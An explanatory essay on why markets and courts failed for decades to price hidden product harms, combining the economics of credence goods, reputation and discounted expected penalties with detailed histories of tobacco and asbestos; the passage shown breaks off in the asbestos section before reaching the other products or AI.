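# Products whose hidden harms went unpriced until disaster or litigation: tobacco, asbestos, leaded gasoline, Vioxx, the Boeing 737 MAX, and the comparison with AI

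## What does it mean for a market to price a hidden harm?

A market prices a harm when the firm that causes it has to bear its expected cost, through lost sales, a lower share price, insurance premiums, fines or damages. The firm then has a financial reason to make its product safer or to stop selling it. A latent harm, one that exists or is building up but that buyers cannot yet see, can escape this for years. Five products are well-known examples:

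- Cigarettes cause lung cancer, and manufacturers went on disputing the link for decades after medical researchers had published it.
- Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that builders and shipyards used for insulation, causes lung disease and cancers that often appear decades after a worker breathes in the dust.
- Leaded gasoline contained an additive that stopped engines from knocking, and car exhaust spread the lead, which damages children's brains, through the air of whole cities.
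- Vioxx, a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks.
- The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, had flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Buyers kept buying all five products, and investors kept investing, for months or decades before sales, prices, law or design changed enough to reduce the harm substantially. Any comparison with AI depends on why this correction came so late.

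### Four channels

The cost of a harm can reach a firm's accounts through buyers, investors, insurers and courts. Buyers can walk away or pay less. Investors can sell their shares or charge more for new money. Courts can award damages, and regulators' fines belong under the same heading, since they reach the accounts in the same way. (A regulator can also ban a product outright, which corrects the harm without pricing it.)

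Insurers influence their clients' behavior through premiums, exclusions, and the safety standards they require for coverage. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes commercial landlords in disaster-prone areas who, after their premiums rose, made their buildings safer with new roofs and other improvements to get better rates. Storm damage is easier to price because it is visible and insurers have long records of it, whereas nobody has such a record for a harm that has not yet produced a claim.

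Buyers and courts matter most here, because investors and insurers mostly respond to what they expect buyers and courts to do. Investors worry that a dangerous product will lead to lost sales and lawsuits, and insurers set liability premiums by estimating what courts will award. If customers will never notice the harm and no court will ever trace it, investors and insurers have little reason to price it.

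### What buyers can find out

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, describes the usual scheme, which builds on Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. Darby and Karni (1973) added a third category, credence goods, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. The buyer cannot judge the quality of a credence good even afterwards. For example, a driver who pays for a car repair may never learn whether the car needed it.

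The scheme also has a class of ordinary goods, whose characteristics everybody knows, and Dulleck and colleagues give petrol as an example. Petrol fits that description for a driver who wants to get to work, but no driver could tell from using leaded petrol what the lead was doing to children along the road. The labels fit the separate characteristics of a product better than the product as a whole. A smoker knows how a cigarette tastes after one puff but learns nothing from smoking it about the chance of lung cancer. To see that risk, researchers have to compare large numbers of smokers with large numbers of non-smokers, which no single customer can do.

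*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of what happens to a market when buyers cannot see quality. Its model is about used cars. Suppose owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from nothing to $2,000, and buyers would value each car at one and a half times as much. Every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them must sell at one price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay $1,000. Cutting the price to $750 drives out the better of the remaining cars, and the average value falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so the market disappears.

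In Akerlof's model, buyers know that bad cars exist and protect themselves by offering less, which can make the market disappear. The markets for the five products survived because buyers who suspect nothing offer the full price. A hidden harm can therefore persist in a large and growing market. As in Akerlof's model, though, a rival with a safer product cannot charge extra for safety that customers cannot check, so it gains little by making one.

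Reputation is supposed to solve this problem. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that the prospect of repeat sales can keep a firm honest without any help from the law if the price is far enough above cost. A firm that sells low quality at the high-quality price makes a quick profit but loses its customers for good, along with the margin it would have earned on future sales. It will stay honest if the present value of that margin exceeds the quick profit.

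Klein and Leffler's condition for honesty is easy to meet when the interest rate is 5% and customers discover the cheating after a year, because cheating then pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the honest yearly profit. But the model assumes that customers talk to each other freely and that all of them know about the cheating by the next time they buy. If discovery takes 30 years instead, cheating pays once it earns about 1.3 times the honest profit each year, because three decades of extra income outweigh the later loss of customers. For a pure credence characteristic, customers never find out from their own purchases, so the prospect of losing repeat sales doesn't deter the firm from cheating. Klein and Leffler note that cheating is a less severe problem when buyers return often and when they can check more of the quality before buying.

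### The expected penalty

When buyers cannot punish a firm, the threat that remains is mostly legal. The standard way to measure that threat goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker treated offenders as people making an ordinary choice: they offend when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and resources. What deters them is the likelihood of punishment together with its size. For a harm that comes to light years later, the formula also needs a term for delay:

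expected penalty = p × S / (1 + r)^t

Here p is the probability that anyone will hold the firm responsible, S is the sanction, r is the yearly interest rate and t is the number of years until the firm pays. The sanction covers fines, damages and any reputational penalty, which is the value a firm loses because customers, suppliers, staff or investors offer it worse terms. The formula divides by (1 + r)^t because a firm can meet a bill due in 25 years by setting aside a much smaller sum now.

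In a hypothetical example of the formula, a product will do $100 million of damage, a court that finds the firm responsible will make it pay exactly that amount, and the interest rate is 8%. The firm could prevent the damage today for $20 million.

| The harm | p | t | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, traceable and immediate | 90% | 1 year | $83 million |
| Hard to trace to the product | 30% | 1 year | $28 million |
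| Hard to trace, and the firm hides evidence | 10% | 1 year | $9 million |
| Visible and traceable in the end, but slow | 90% | 25 years | $13 million |
| Hard to trace, hidden and slow | 10% | 25 years | $1.5 million |

A firm that cares only about money spends the $20 million on prevention in only the first two cases. In the fourth case, the firm is almost certain to pay in full, but prevention is still a bad investment, only because of the wait. To make prevention worthwhile in the last case, the court would have to impose about $1.4 billion, or about 14 times the damage. Many firms could not pay that. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and liability beyond its assets does not deter it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists the chance that a party will escape suit and the chance that it cannot pay in full among the main factors in choosing between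 lawsuits and direct safety regulation.

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, applied this kind of calculation to a decision by the chemical company DuPont, which used a toxic compound, PFOA, to make Teflon. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had entered the water supplies of communities near a plant. An incinerator would have cut the emissions for about $19 million in 1984 dollars, and the company did not install one. It later paid more than $1.1 billion in disclosed sanctions and settlement commitments, but most of that came in 2005 and 2017, so its value in 1984 was only about $100 million. Leaving reputation aside, the incinerator made financial sense only if the executives put their chance of being caught above 19%, and Shapira and Zingales find it hard to believe that they did. The 19% threshold depends on the interest rates of 1984, when Treasury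 bills paid 9.8%. At a lower rate, the 1984 value of the future sanctions would have been higher, and a smaller chance of detection would have justified the incinerator.

The formula also treats a firm as a single long-term owner, which probably overstates the threat. By the time news about PFOA began to emerge, the DuPont decision-makers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press coverage.

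### What lowers the probability and lengthens the wait

Concealment means withholding, shaping or disputing evidence of harm that a firm holds or could easily obtain. A firm can therefore conceal a harm by declining to investigate it. Shapira and Zingales found that DuPont both withheld evidence and declined to gather it. Recipients of a 1994 memo on PFOA's effects got numbered copies and had to return them for shredding. Three years earlier, company scientists had asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and the executives eventually decided to "do the study after we are sued." Concealment lowers p, and it also tends to raise t because it delays claims.

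Causation is diffuse when a harm is spread over many people or shares its symptoms with common conditions, so that nobody can confidently trace a single injury to the product. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, uses the example of a lung cancer that might come from medical X-rays, smoking or a chemical plant, and argues that a fixed threshold of proof, such as 50%, can distort a firm's incentives. If a town would have 100 cases of a disease anyway and pollution from a factory adds 40 more, the chance that the factory caused any particular case is 40 in 140, or 29%. None of the 140 patients can meet a 50% threshold, so the factory pays nothing for the 40 cases it caused. If it had added 150 cases, each patient's chance would be 60%, and the factory could have to pay for all 250.

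Such claims can succeed when somebody pays for statistical evidence. In the DuPont litigation, the victims' lawyers spent settlement money on research, offering residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview. About 65,000 people took part. An independent panel then linked the chemical to six diseases, and the plaintiffs used those links to win a $670 million settlement in 2017. Shapira and Zingales describe the strategy as unheard-of, so victims of the next product can't count on it.

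Latency is the time between exposure or sale and visible injury, and it comes in two forms. Asbestos is a slow-acting harm. The fibres start their damage when a worker inhales them, but the illness appears decades later. By the time doctors can count the cases, many more people are already injured, and taking the product off the market does nothing for them. The 737 MAX had a dormant defect. Its software injured nobody until a sensor failed, so a repair at any time before the first crash would have prevented all the deaths. But a dormant defect produces no early cases to study, and a fleet with a fatal flaw can have the same accident-free record as a safe one. It is also unpredictable when the defect will cause harm. A flaw with a one-in-ten chance of being triggered each year will lie dormant for ten years on average, but it may be triggered next week, and the injury will then be sudden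 and easy to see.

### Customers and third parties

The channels through which a market can price a harm also depend on whether the injured people do business with the firm. Customers, suppliers and investors who feel cheated can go elsewhere, but third parties have no business to take away. A column on VoxEU gives this as the reason misconduct against outsiders should leave a firm's terms of trade unchanged. The share prices of firms fined by British regulators show the same difference between harm to trading partners and harm to outsiders.

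Smokers and Vioxx patients used the product themselves. Children who breathed exhaust fumes had bought nothing and could rely only on courts and regulators. Many asbestos workers and all the passengers on the 737 MAX are harder to classify, because they dealt with an employer or an airline that had bought from the manufacturer. Strictly, they were third parties to the manufacturer, but an airline loses money when passengers refuse to board, so it has its own reasons to complain to Boeing.

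### What a share price measures

Researchers who want to know whether investors have priced a harm usually run an event study. They take the return on a company's shares around the day of some news and subtract the return they would have expected given the wider market's movement. If a $50 billion company's shares normally move in step with the market but drop 8% on a day when the market drops 1%, the news accounts for the other 7%, or $3.5 billion.

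That sum is investors' revised estimate of what the news will cost the company in lost sales, fines and damages. It leaves out any costs they already expected before the announcement and any suffering for which the company will never pay. Tomei and colleagues likewise point out that investment decisions in general are based on expected private returns, which exclude harm to others unless somebody deliberately adds it.

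A harm can stay unpriced even when investors know all about it. A DuPont shareholder in 1984 who had read every internal memo and put the chance of detection at 10% would have voted against the incinerator because, on Shapira and Zingales's figures, it cost about $19 million and the expected legal bill was about $10 million. Their most cautious estimate of the health costs to people living near the plant was $369 million.

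## Why did cigarettes keep selling after the link to cancer was public?

By the end of 1953, Americans could read in popular magazines that cigarettes cause lung cancer. *Reader's Digest* had run "Cancer by the Carton", and *Time* had run "Beyond Any Doubt". Sales fell for two years and then recovered. According to the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), consumption peaked in the early 1960s at about 4,400 cigarettes a year per adult, or 12 a day, counting nonsmokers. Many smokers must have heard the news and kept buying, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

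### The evidence by the mid-1950s

Cigarette smoking became a mass habit long before anyone could measure the harm. Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900, more than 1,300 in 1930 and more than 3,000 in 1950. Almost nobody died of lung cancer in 1900, and the disease increased decades after smoking did. Because of this lag, people could attribute the increase to other causes, including better diagnosis, longer lives, asphalt and car exhaust. This history comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D* (2004), the testimony of a Harvard historian whom the government paid as an expert in its case against the cigarette companies.

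Two studies published in 1950 greatly improved the evidence. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham interviewed 684 lung cancer patients about their smoking and compared them with similar people without the disease. Graham, a surgeon who smoked heavily, had doubted the link. In Britain, Richard Doll and Bradford Hill did much the same with almost 650 patients. Case-control studies like these start with people who are already ill and look back at their past. The results can be wrong if patients exaggerate how much they smoked or if interviewers expect certain answers, so Doll and Hill did not tell their interviewers who had cancer.

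A cohort study avoids this problem by recording people's habits first and then waiting to see who falls ill. Doll and Hill followed some 40,000 British doctors and found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of non-smokers. The American Cancer Society followed 180,000 older men and announced in June 1954 that heavy smokers were dying of the disease at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar non-smokers.

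In September 1953 the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* thought the association between smoking and cancer was strong enough to count as proof in the everyday sense of the word. The American Cancer Society was more cautious in 1954 and spoke only of a justified suspicion. By 1957 a study group from four American health bodies had concluded that the link was beyond reasonable doubt. A fair-minded smoker could probably still doubt the link in 1954, but that was much harder by 1957, when sales were growing again.

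### A short dip in sales

Smokers did react at first. Calfee, in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), reports that sales per person, which had risen almost continuously since 1931, fell by 3% in 1953 and another 6% in 1954. Sales rebounded strongly in 1955 and kept growing into the early 1960s, even though the new studies were more convincing than the old ones.

Later health news had a similar effect. Economists can estimate the effect by fitting a demand equation to the years before the antismoking campaign, using it to project what sales would have been without the campaign, and comparing the projection with actual sales. By this estimate, major events such as the Surgeon General's report of 1964 cut consumption per person by 4% to 5%, but only briefly. Persistent publicity, supported by other public policies, reduced smoking much more. Without it, Americans would probably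 have smoked 20% to 30% more in 1975 than they did.

The first four-year decline in smoking came during a run of antismoking advertisements that ended in 1970, according to Warner (2004). The advertisements did not reach everyone equally. In the early 1960s, college graduates smoked at about the same rate as people who had not finished high school. By the mid-1970s, the graduates' rate was nearly 10 percentage points lower, because many of them had quit while the rate among the least educated had hardly changed.

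News of the link to cancer had a large effect on smokers only when it was repeated. The tobacco industry therefore benefited from making the link look unsettled, since each year of apparent controversy weakened a message that smokers would otherwise have heard repeatedly.

### The Frank Statement and the research committee

In December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, called the heads of the other large manufacturers to a meeting. All but Liggett's came to the Plaza Hotel in New York on December 14. They had stopped meeting in 1939, after a conviction for price fixing, but were now worried enough to risk it. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Its head, John Hill, doubted that calling the harm unproven would be enough, because the companies would look self-interested. He suggested that they sponsor research, and on December 28 they approved the Tobacco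 Industry Research Committee.

In January 1954, tobacco companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in 448 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health and that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. They also promised to help pay for research into every aspect of tobacco and health.

The committee was not independent. Its first chairman had just retired as president of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and its executive director was a Hill & Knowlton employee with no scientific background. Company lawyers oversaw its work with lawsuits in mind. Testifying for the U.S. Department of Justice, Brandt said the committee's grants went mainly to basic research on how cancers form, which did little to help judge the risks of smoking. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by its successor body, only one in six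 said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. News stories about new findings typically included a comment from the committee that there was nothing new in them and that the studies were "merely" statistical.

Some of the companies' own scientists disagreed. In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, the R. J. Reynolds chemist Claude Teague reviewed the literature and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman isolated several suspected or known carcinogens from Camel cigarette smoke in 1956. In 1962 Rodgman wrote that much of the company's data remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or patentable material. The best-known description of the strategy, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson document reproduced in *Conspiring to Fight Science*.

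Creating doubt works especially well for a credence characteristic such as the risk of cancer. Smokers couldn't judge that risk from their own experience, so they had to rely on researchers' comparisons, which the industry attacked. For people who enjoyed smoking, it was enough that the experts seemed to disagree, so the companies didn't need to convince anybody that cigarettes were safe.

The campaign's effect on beliefs is harder to measure. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999, 92% did. A 1970 study for R. J. Reynolds found that 68% of smokers either agreed that moderate smoking was safe or said they didn't know. In 1977 a psychologist reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, that almost half of smokers had not fully accepted that smoking was dangerous.

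These polls fit the view that the campaign worked, but they can't prove it, because none of them compares people who saw the industry's messages with people who didn't. Smokers also have their own reasons to disbelieve bad news about smoking. The Frank Statement had no obvious immediate effect on sales, which fell faster in 1954 than in the year before. If the campaign mattered, it probably did so through two or more decades of repetition.

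### Addiction

Some smokers believed the warnings but kept smoking because they were addicted. Klein and Leffler's account of reputation depends on the threat of lost repeat sales, and addiction weakens that threat. In 1959, a group of cancer researchers noted that people would generally have regarded the evidence as beyond dispute if the product had been new, without hundreds of millions of addicted users and a large industry behind it.

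Many smokers have also believed that they would quit before the damage was done. Since the illness takes decades to appear, that would be a reasonable plan if quitting were easy. But a smoker who starts at 18 may discover at 30 that addiction makes quitting hard, and by then the information about cancer is much less useful than it would have been before the first cigarette.

Tobacco companies were partly responsible for the strength of the addiction. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that manufacturers had manipulated nicotine to increase and prolong addiction.

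Still, addiction explains why people kept smoking better than it explains why they started. Consumption per adult rose to a record after 1954, so new smokers must have been joining or existing ones must have been smoking more. Beliefs and advertising must help explain the new smokers, at least.

### Did regulators suppress the warnings?

Calfee, a former FTC economist, puts much of the blame for the recovery on the FTC. In the early 1950s the smaller manufacturers tried to win customers by scaring them about other brands. Lorillard, which had 6% of the market, launched Kent in 1952 with a new filter and advertised it as health protection. Philip Morris promised that its brand "takes the fear out of smoking".

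Advertising that played on fear hurt the industry as a whole because it reminded smokers of cancer, but it could benefit a small firm. Suppose a scare campaign shrinks the total market by 5% and moves 1% of the original market to the firm that runs it. A firm with a 6% share loses 0.3 points from the shrinkage and gains 1 point, so it comes out ahead. A firm with a 35% share loses 1.75 points and gains the same 1 point, so it ends up worse off. Consistent with this, all four of the smaller manufacturers used fear in their advertising, while the two dominant ones, R. J. Reynolds and American Tobacco, never did.

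In the fall of 1954 the FTC circulated draft rules against any mention of throats, lungs or doctors, and against claims about tar and nicotine without scientific proof. The rules explicitly allowed companies to advertise taste and pleasure. Advertisements that frightened smokers disappeared within months, and sales recovered.

In 1957, health experts began to argue that less tar would probably mean less cancer. Manufacturers then competed to advertise the lowest tar, and average tar and nicotine levels fell by nearly 40% by the end of 1959. In early 1960 the FTC announced that it had negotiated an end to tar claims, and the levels almost stopped falling. When the Surgeon General's report came out in 1964, no manufacturer could use it to scare customers away from its rivals. Sales per person fell by 3.5% that year and rebounded over the next two years.

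The argument is good, and it goes against the common assumption that competing sellers will always stay silent about a danger they share. But the fear advertising coincided with the first big wave of cancer news, so it's difficult to say which drove smokers away. The industry was also trying to end this kind of competition before the FTC stepped in. Hill & Knowlton told the companies in an early assessment that none of them would seek an advantage by implying its product was less risky than the others.

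That plan might well have failed without help, since Kent was still advertising health protection in 1954. Most plausibly, the FTC enforced a truce that the large companies wanted but could not easily have enforced themselves. If so, Calfee is right that competition spread the warnings and that regulation helped stop it, but the manufacturers helped stop it too.

The advertisements also gave worried smokers a reason to change brands instead of quitting, though the protection they promised was often imaginary. Filter brands grew from 10% of sales in 1954 to 35% in 1957. Over the same period, manufacturers modified the filters to improve flavor until most of these cigarettes yielded about as much tar as unfiltered ones. Kent produced six times as much tar in 1955 as it had in 1952. Calfee credits later, real reductions in tar with roughly proportionate falls in lung cancer deaths. Other researchers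 have since concluded that milder smoke is easier to inhale deeply and that smokers compensate by puffing harder or smoking more, which cancels the benefit.

### Did smokers overestimate the risk?

The economist W. Kip Viscusi disputes the idea that smokers underestimated the danger, arguing from surveys that people, including smokers, overestimate a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer. The 1957 study group put the lifetime risk of dying of the disease at one in ten for men who smoked more than two packs a day, so a respondent who guesses that 30 or 40 out of 100 smokers will get it is far too pessimistic. If most people think this way, smokers have accepted a risk they believe is larger than it is, and more accurate information would not make them stop.

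One reply is that a question about 100 smokers doesn't measure what people believe about their own risk. In a 1995 national survey, 30% to 40% of smokers did not acknowledge that they faced a higher risk of heart disease and cancer. A person can also overestimate the danger of lifelong smoking while underestimating the chance of becoming a lifelong smoker. Lung cancer is only one of the diseases smoking causes, so someone who overestimates that risk may still underestimate the total.

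Viscusi's surveys came long after the 1964 report and the warning labels. They can't show that smokers overestimated the risk in 1954, when fewer than half of Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. His argument therefore defends the choices people made in the 1980s much better than it explains the recovery in sales in the 1950s.

### Decades of failed lawsuits

The companies argued in court that smokers had always known the risks and were themselves to blame, while maintaining in public that the risks were unproven. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, note that individual smokers' lawsuits were unsuccessful for decades. In the formula for the expected penalty, p was close to zero for each smoker who sued, so the size of the damages hardly mattered.

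In the 1990s, internal company documents became public, and researchers published the first study of them in 1995. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) recounts that such documents showed the industry had known its products were addictive and caused cancer. In the same decade, states began to sue for their own losses. Mississippi sued first, seeking the money it had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

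The states still had to prove wrongdoing, and Viscusi and Hersch thought the states were unlikely to succeed. They also dispute that the states had lost money. By Viscusi's estimate, each pack of cigarettes cost the public about $0.58 in medical care, plus smaller items such as lost taxes, but saved $1.26 in pensions and $0.24 in nursing homes because smokers die earlier. The net saving was $0.32 a pack. Mississippi called this reasoning "ghoulish" and asked the court to exclude it. The litigation had moved far from the main harm, since neither side's calculation puts any value on the years of life that smokers lose.

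### The Master Settlement Agreement

No court ever decided the question, because all 50 states settled. Four did so separately, for a total of $36.8 billion. On November 23, 1998, the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the largest cigarette manufacturers, who promised them $206 billion over 25 years. The agreement also banned cartoon characters and outdoor advertising, and closed the industry's research council, which had succeeded the 1954 committee.

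The annual settlement payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell in the future, whereas a court normally sets damages according to harm already done. Viscusi and Hersch estimate the cost at about $0.40 a pack, including the four separate settlements, and describe it as effectively an excise tax. The charge would be the same for a completely safe cigarette. Companies that entered the market after 1998 have to make equivalent payments, even though they can't have deceived anyone in the past.

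Smokers ended up paying for the Master Settlement Agreement. Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon (2004), in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, found that the price of a pack rose by $0.73 between 1998 and 1999, or $0.64 after allowing for more generous coupons and promotions, well above the $0.40 per pack the companies owed. They suggest that each major company could raise its price with less fear of being undercut because all of them faced the same new cost at the same time, and that the remaining smokers were addicted and therefore less sensitive to price. If the companies had owed a fixed sum regardless of sales, their shareholders would have had to bear it.

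The higher price reduced smoking. Domestic sales dropped from 452 billion cigarettes to 408 billion in 1999, a much steeper fall than in earlier years. So the settlement brought some correction, but by charging the people who had been harmed. Only 3.5% of the settlement money states allocated between 2000 and 2005 went to tobacco control.

The states also gained a financial interest in the industry's survival. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay more than $10 billion in a class action, and the company had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. Several states had sold bonds backed by their future settlement payments, and those bonds lost 20% of their value because investors feared that Philip Morris could not pay. The Illinois Supreme Court later threw out the verdict.

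Other large cases also ended without the feared payments. CSP Daily News' *Cigarette makers lose lawsuit* reports that Florida's supreme court refused to reinstate $145 billion in punitive damages. In the federal case, the companies objected that their promises in the Frank Statement were not false when they made them, but Judge Kessler found that they had deceived the public for more than 50 years. The government had originally hoped to recover $300 billion in past profits, but The Washington Times (2009) reports that an appeals court upheld the decision to let the companies keep them.

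By 2012 consumption had fallen to about 1,200 cigarettes per adult, 73% below the peak. The Surgeon General attributes the decline to many causes, including taxes, advertising restrictions, health reports, nicotine medications and the settlement.

### What tobacco shares show

The settlement did not upset investors. CNNfn's *Lawsuits and your stock* (1998) reported that Philip Morris shares gained 5% in the two and a half weeks after the companies announced the deal. An analyst explained that the deal "removes uncertainty". The shares had already climbed from about $40 in the summer to about $53 on the day of the announcement, partly on rumors of a settlement, so the later gain probably reflects only part of the settlement's effect. Sloan and colleagues found that tobacco shares surged on the day of the agreement but fell below their earlier level the next day.

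From 1990 until the $206 billion settlement, $100 invested in tobacco shares grew to $198, compared with $223 in similar industries. Over the next four years, $100 in tobacco shares grew to $162, compared with $112 in similar industries, while $100 in the S&P 500 fell to $73. Profits from domestic sales returned to their pre-1997 level. These results suggest that the settlement did not seriously hurt shareholders, though, as Sloan and colleagues acknowledge, they don't prove that it made the companies more valuable than they would have been without any lawsuits.

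London Business School's *Established industries often beat new technology* (2015) summarizes research by Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, who ranked tobacco first among American industries for returns since 1900.

High returns on tobacco shares are weak evidence that investors overlooked the harm. If investors had ignored costs that the companies later faced, they would have paid too much for the shares and earned poor returns. High returns mean that the shares were cheap compared with the profits that followed. Dimson suggests that some investors avoid tobacco on principle, which lowers the price and raises the return for everyone else. For example, a share that pays $10 a year forever costs $125 if investors require an 8% return, but only $100 if so many stay away that the rest can demand 10%.

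Fear of lawsuits could have the same effect. *Litigation and the value of tobacco companies* (Sloan, Trogdon and Mathews, 2005) shows in an event study that bad legal news reduced tobacco returns, so investors were clearly watching the courts. The industry's shares also became less sensitive to the wider market after the period of litigation, which may have cut shareholders' required return by at least 2.2%. Litigation risk is unlikely to explain the whole record since 1900, because for the first half of that period the industry was growing very fast, perhaps faster than investors had expected.

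All of these explanations are compatible with the harm having stayed largely unpriced. Investors may have allowed for a catastrophic judgment and earned high returns because it never came. One analyst told CNNfn in 1998 that tobacco companies could settle their lawsuits or get them thrown out, whereas a company with an asbestos case was "looking at bankruptcy".

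## How did asbestos stay profitable while its victims were falling ill?

Lawsuits eventually bankrupted most of the leading asbestos manufacturers, which never happened to the big cigarette companies, but only long after the dangers of asbestos were reported. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring people who breathed it. American use of asbestos kept growing until 1973.

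Asbestos was cheap, strong and fire-resistant, so builders, shipyards and brake makers had good reasons to buy it. Most of the people it injured were workers.

### Three diseases

Asbestosis is a scarring of the lungs caused by inhaled asbestos fibres, which lodge in the tissue and irritate it. The scarring can keep spreading for decades after exposure ends. According to the medical evidence in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (5th Cir. 1973), a federal appeals court ruling on an insulation worker's lawsuit, the disease generally takes 10 to 25 years or more to appear, and each new exposure can make it worse.

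Asbestos also causes lung cancer, but so does smoking, which was common in the trades that used asbestos. Asbestos is the only demonstrated cause of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The disease can follow fairly light exposure and usually kills within a year or two of diagnosis. In a 2005 study of asbestos litigation, the research organization RAND put the typical gap between first exposure and disease at 20 to 40 years.

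It is hard to prove that a particular company's asbestos made a worker ill. A worker's lung cancer may have nothing to do with asbestos. Mesothelioma is almost certainly caused by it, but someone who handled a dozen brands of insulation over a career can't show whose fibres were responsible.

### How much of the harm is visible when use peaks?

Suppose exposure to asbestos dust grows 5% a year until it peaks, then shrinks 5% a year, and a fixed share of exposures leads to disease exactly 30 years later. In the peak year, the only visible cases come from exposures at least 30 years old, which make up 1/1.05^30, or 23%, of all exposure so far. Total exposure after the peak will equal total exposure before it. So of every 100 people who will ever fall ill, about 12 have done so by the peak year. Another 38 have already inhaled the dust that will make them ill but don't know it, and a complete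 ban that day would save the remaining 50.

Faster growth makes the product look safer. If exposure rises by 10% a year to a peak and then falls by 10% a year, only about 3 of every 100 eventual cases are visible when exposure peaks.

The real figures for asbestos look similar. In 1982 William Nicholson and colleagues projected 432,465 American deaths from asbestos-related cancers between 1965 and 2029. Only 11% of those deaths came before the end of 1974, just after asbestos use peaked, and the yearly toll was highest in the early 1990s. Other researchers disputed the projection. A study for the manufacturer Johns-Manville predicted only about 40,000 cancers for 1985 to 2009, compared with the 229,000 deaths Nicholson's team expected in that period. RAND checked the Nicholson projection for mesothelioma against cancer registries in five separate years and found it between 10% too low and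 20% too high, a good result for such a forecast. The registry data could not confirm or refute the much larger projected number of lung cancers.

Latency also misled researchers. In 1945 a survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that covering pipes was a relatively safe job. But 95% of the men had worked in the trade for less than ten years, so few could have had detectable disease yet. The survey also warned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases. Manufacturers were still relying on the survey in court about 25 years later.

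### What the companies knew

According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, the first descriptions of asbestos disease appeared in 1918, and American and Canadian insurers soon began refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers' response to the risk hurt the workers, but not the firms that sold the asbestos.

In 1928 and 1929 the British physician E. R. A. Merewether and the engineer C. W. Price surveyed asbestos textile factories for the government. They reported in 1930 that about a quarter of the 363 workers Merewether examined had scarred lungs, and that the disease was much more common among those with long service. Britain introduced dust controls for these factories in 1931. In the United States, an expert witness for the manufacturers later testified that the danger of asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s.

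The danger was common knowledge among specialists, but workers were less likely to hear of it, partly because the industry discouraged publicity. In 1935 an editor at the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos, for permission to run an article on asbestosis. Common Dreams (2024) quotes the letter, in which the editor acknowledged that Simpson had always asked the magazine to publish nothing on the subject "for certain obvious reasons". Simpson then wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos" the better.

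The next year, Brown arranged for nine companies to fund animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, at about $5,000 a year. Under the terms described in the Illinois Appellate Court's *Rodarmel v. Pneumo Abex, L.L.C.* (2011), the companies would own the results, decide whether to publish them, and approve any manuscript first.

In 1943 the laboratory's director, LeRoy Gardner, told Brown that 8 of 11 mice had developed malignant lung tumors after breathing asbestos dust for 15 to 24 months. Gardner reasonably called the result suggestive but not conclusive, because the mice differed in age and strain, some strains develop tumors anyway, and rats, rabbits and other species had shown no increase. When the companies discussed a draft report in 1948, an executive told Brown in Keasbey & Mattison's *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948) that the tumor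 experiments were inconclusive and that the whole paragraph on them should be cut. The laboratory published its asbestosis results in 1951 without the tumor findings.

The executive was right that the evidence was inconclusive. But other scientists could have repeated the experiment with better-matched mice if they had known about it. The silence probably delayed the case that asbestos causes cancer by several years rather than decades, because evidence from human patients was accumulating elsewhere. According to the lecture *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, Merewether reported in 1949 that autopsies of 235 people with asbestosis had found lung cancer in 13.2% of them, compared with 1.3% for silicosis, another dust disease. In 1955 Richard Doll, who had also studied smoking among British doctors, showed that men with heavy exposure in an asbestos factory had died of lung cancer at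 ten times the normal rate.

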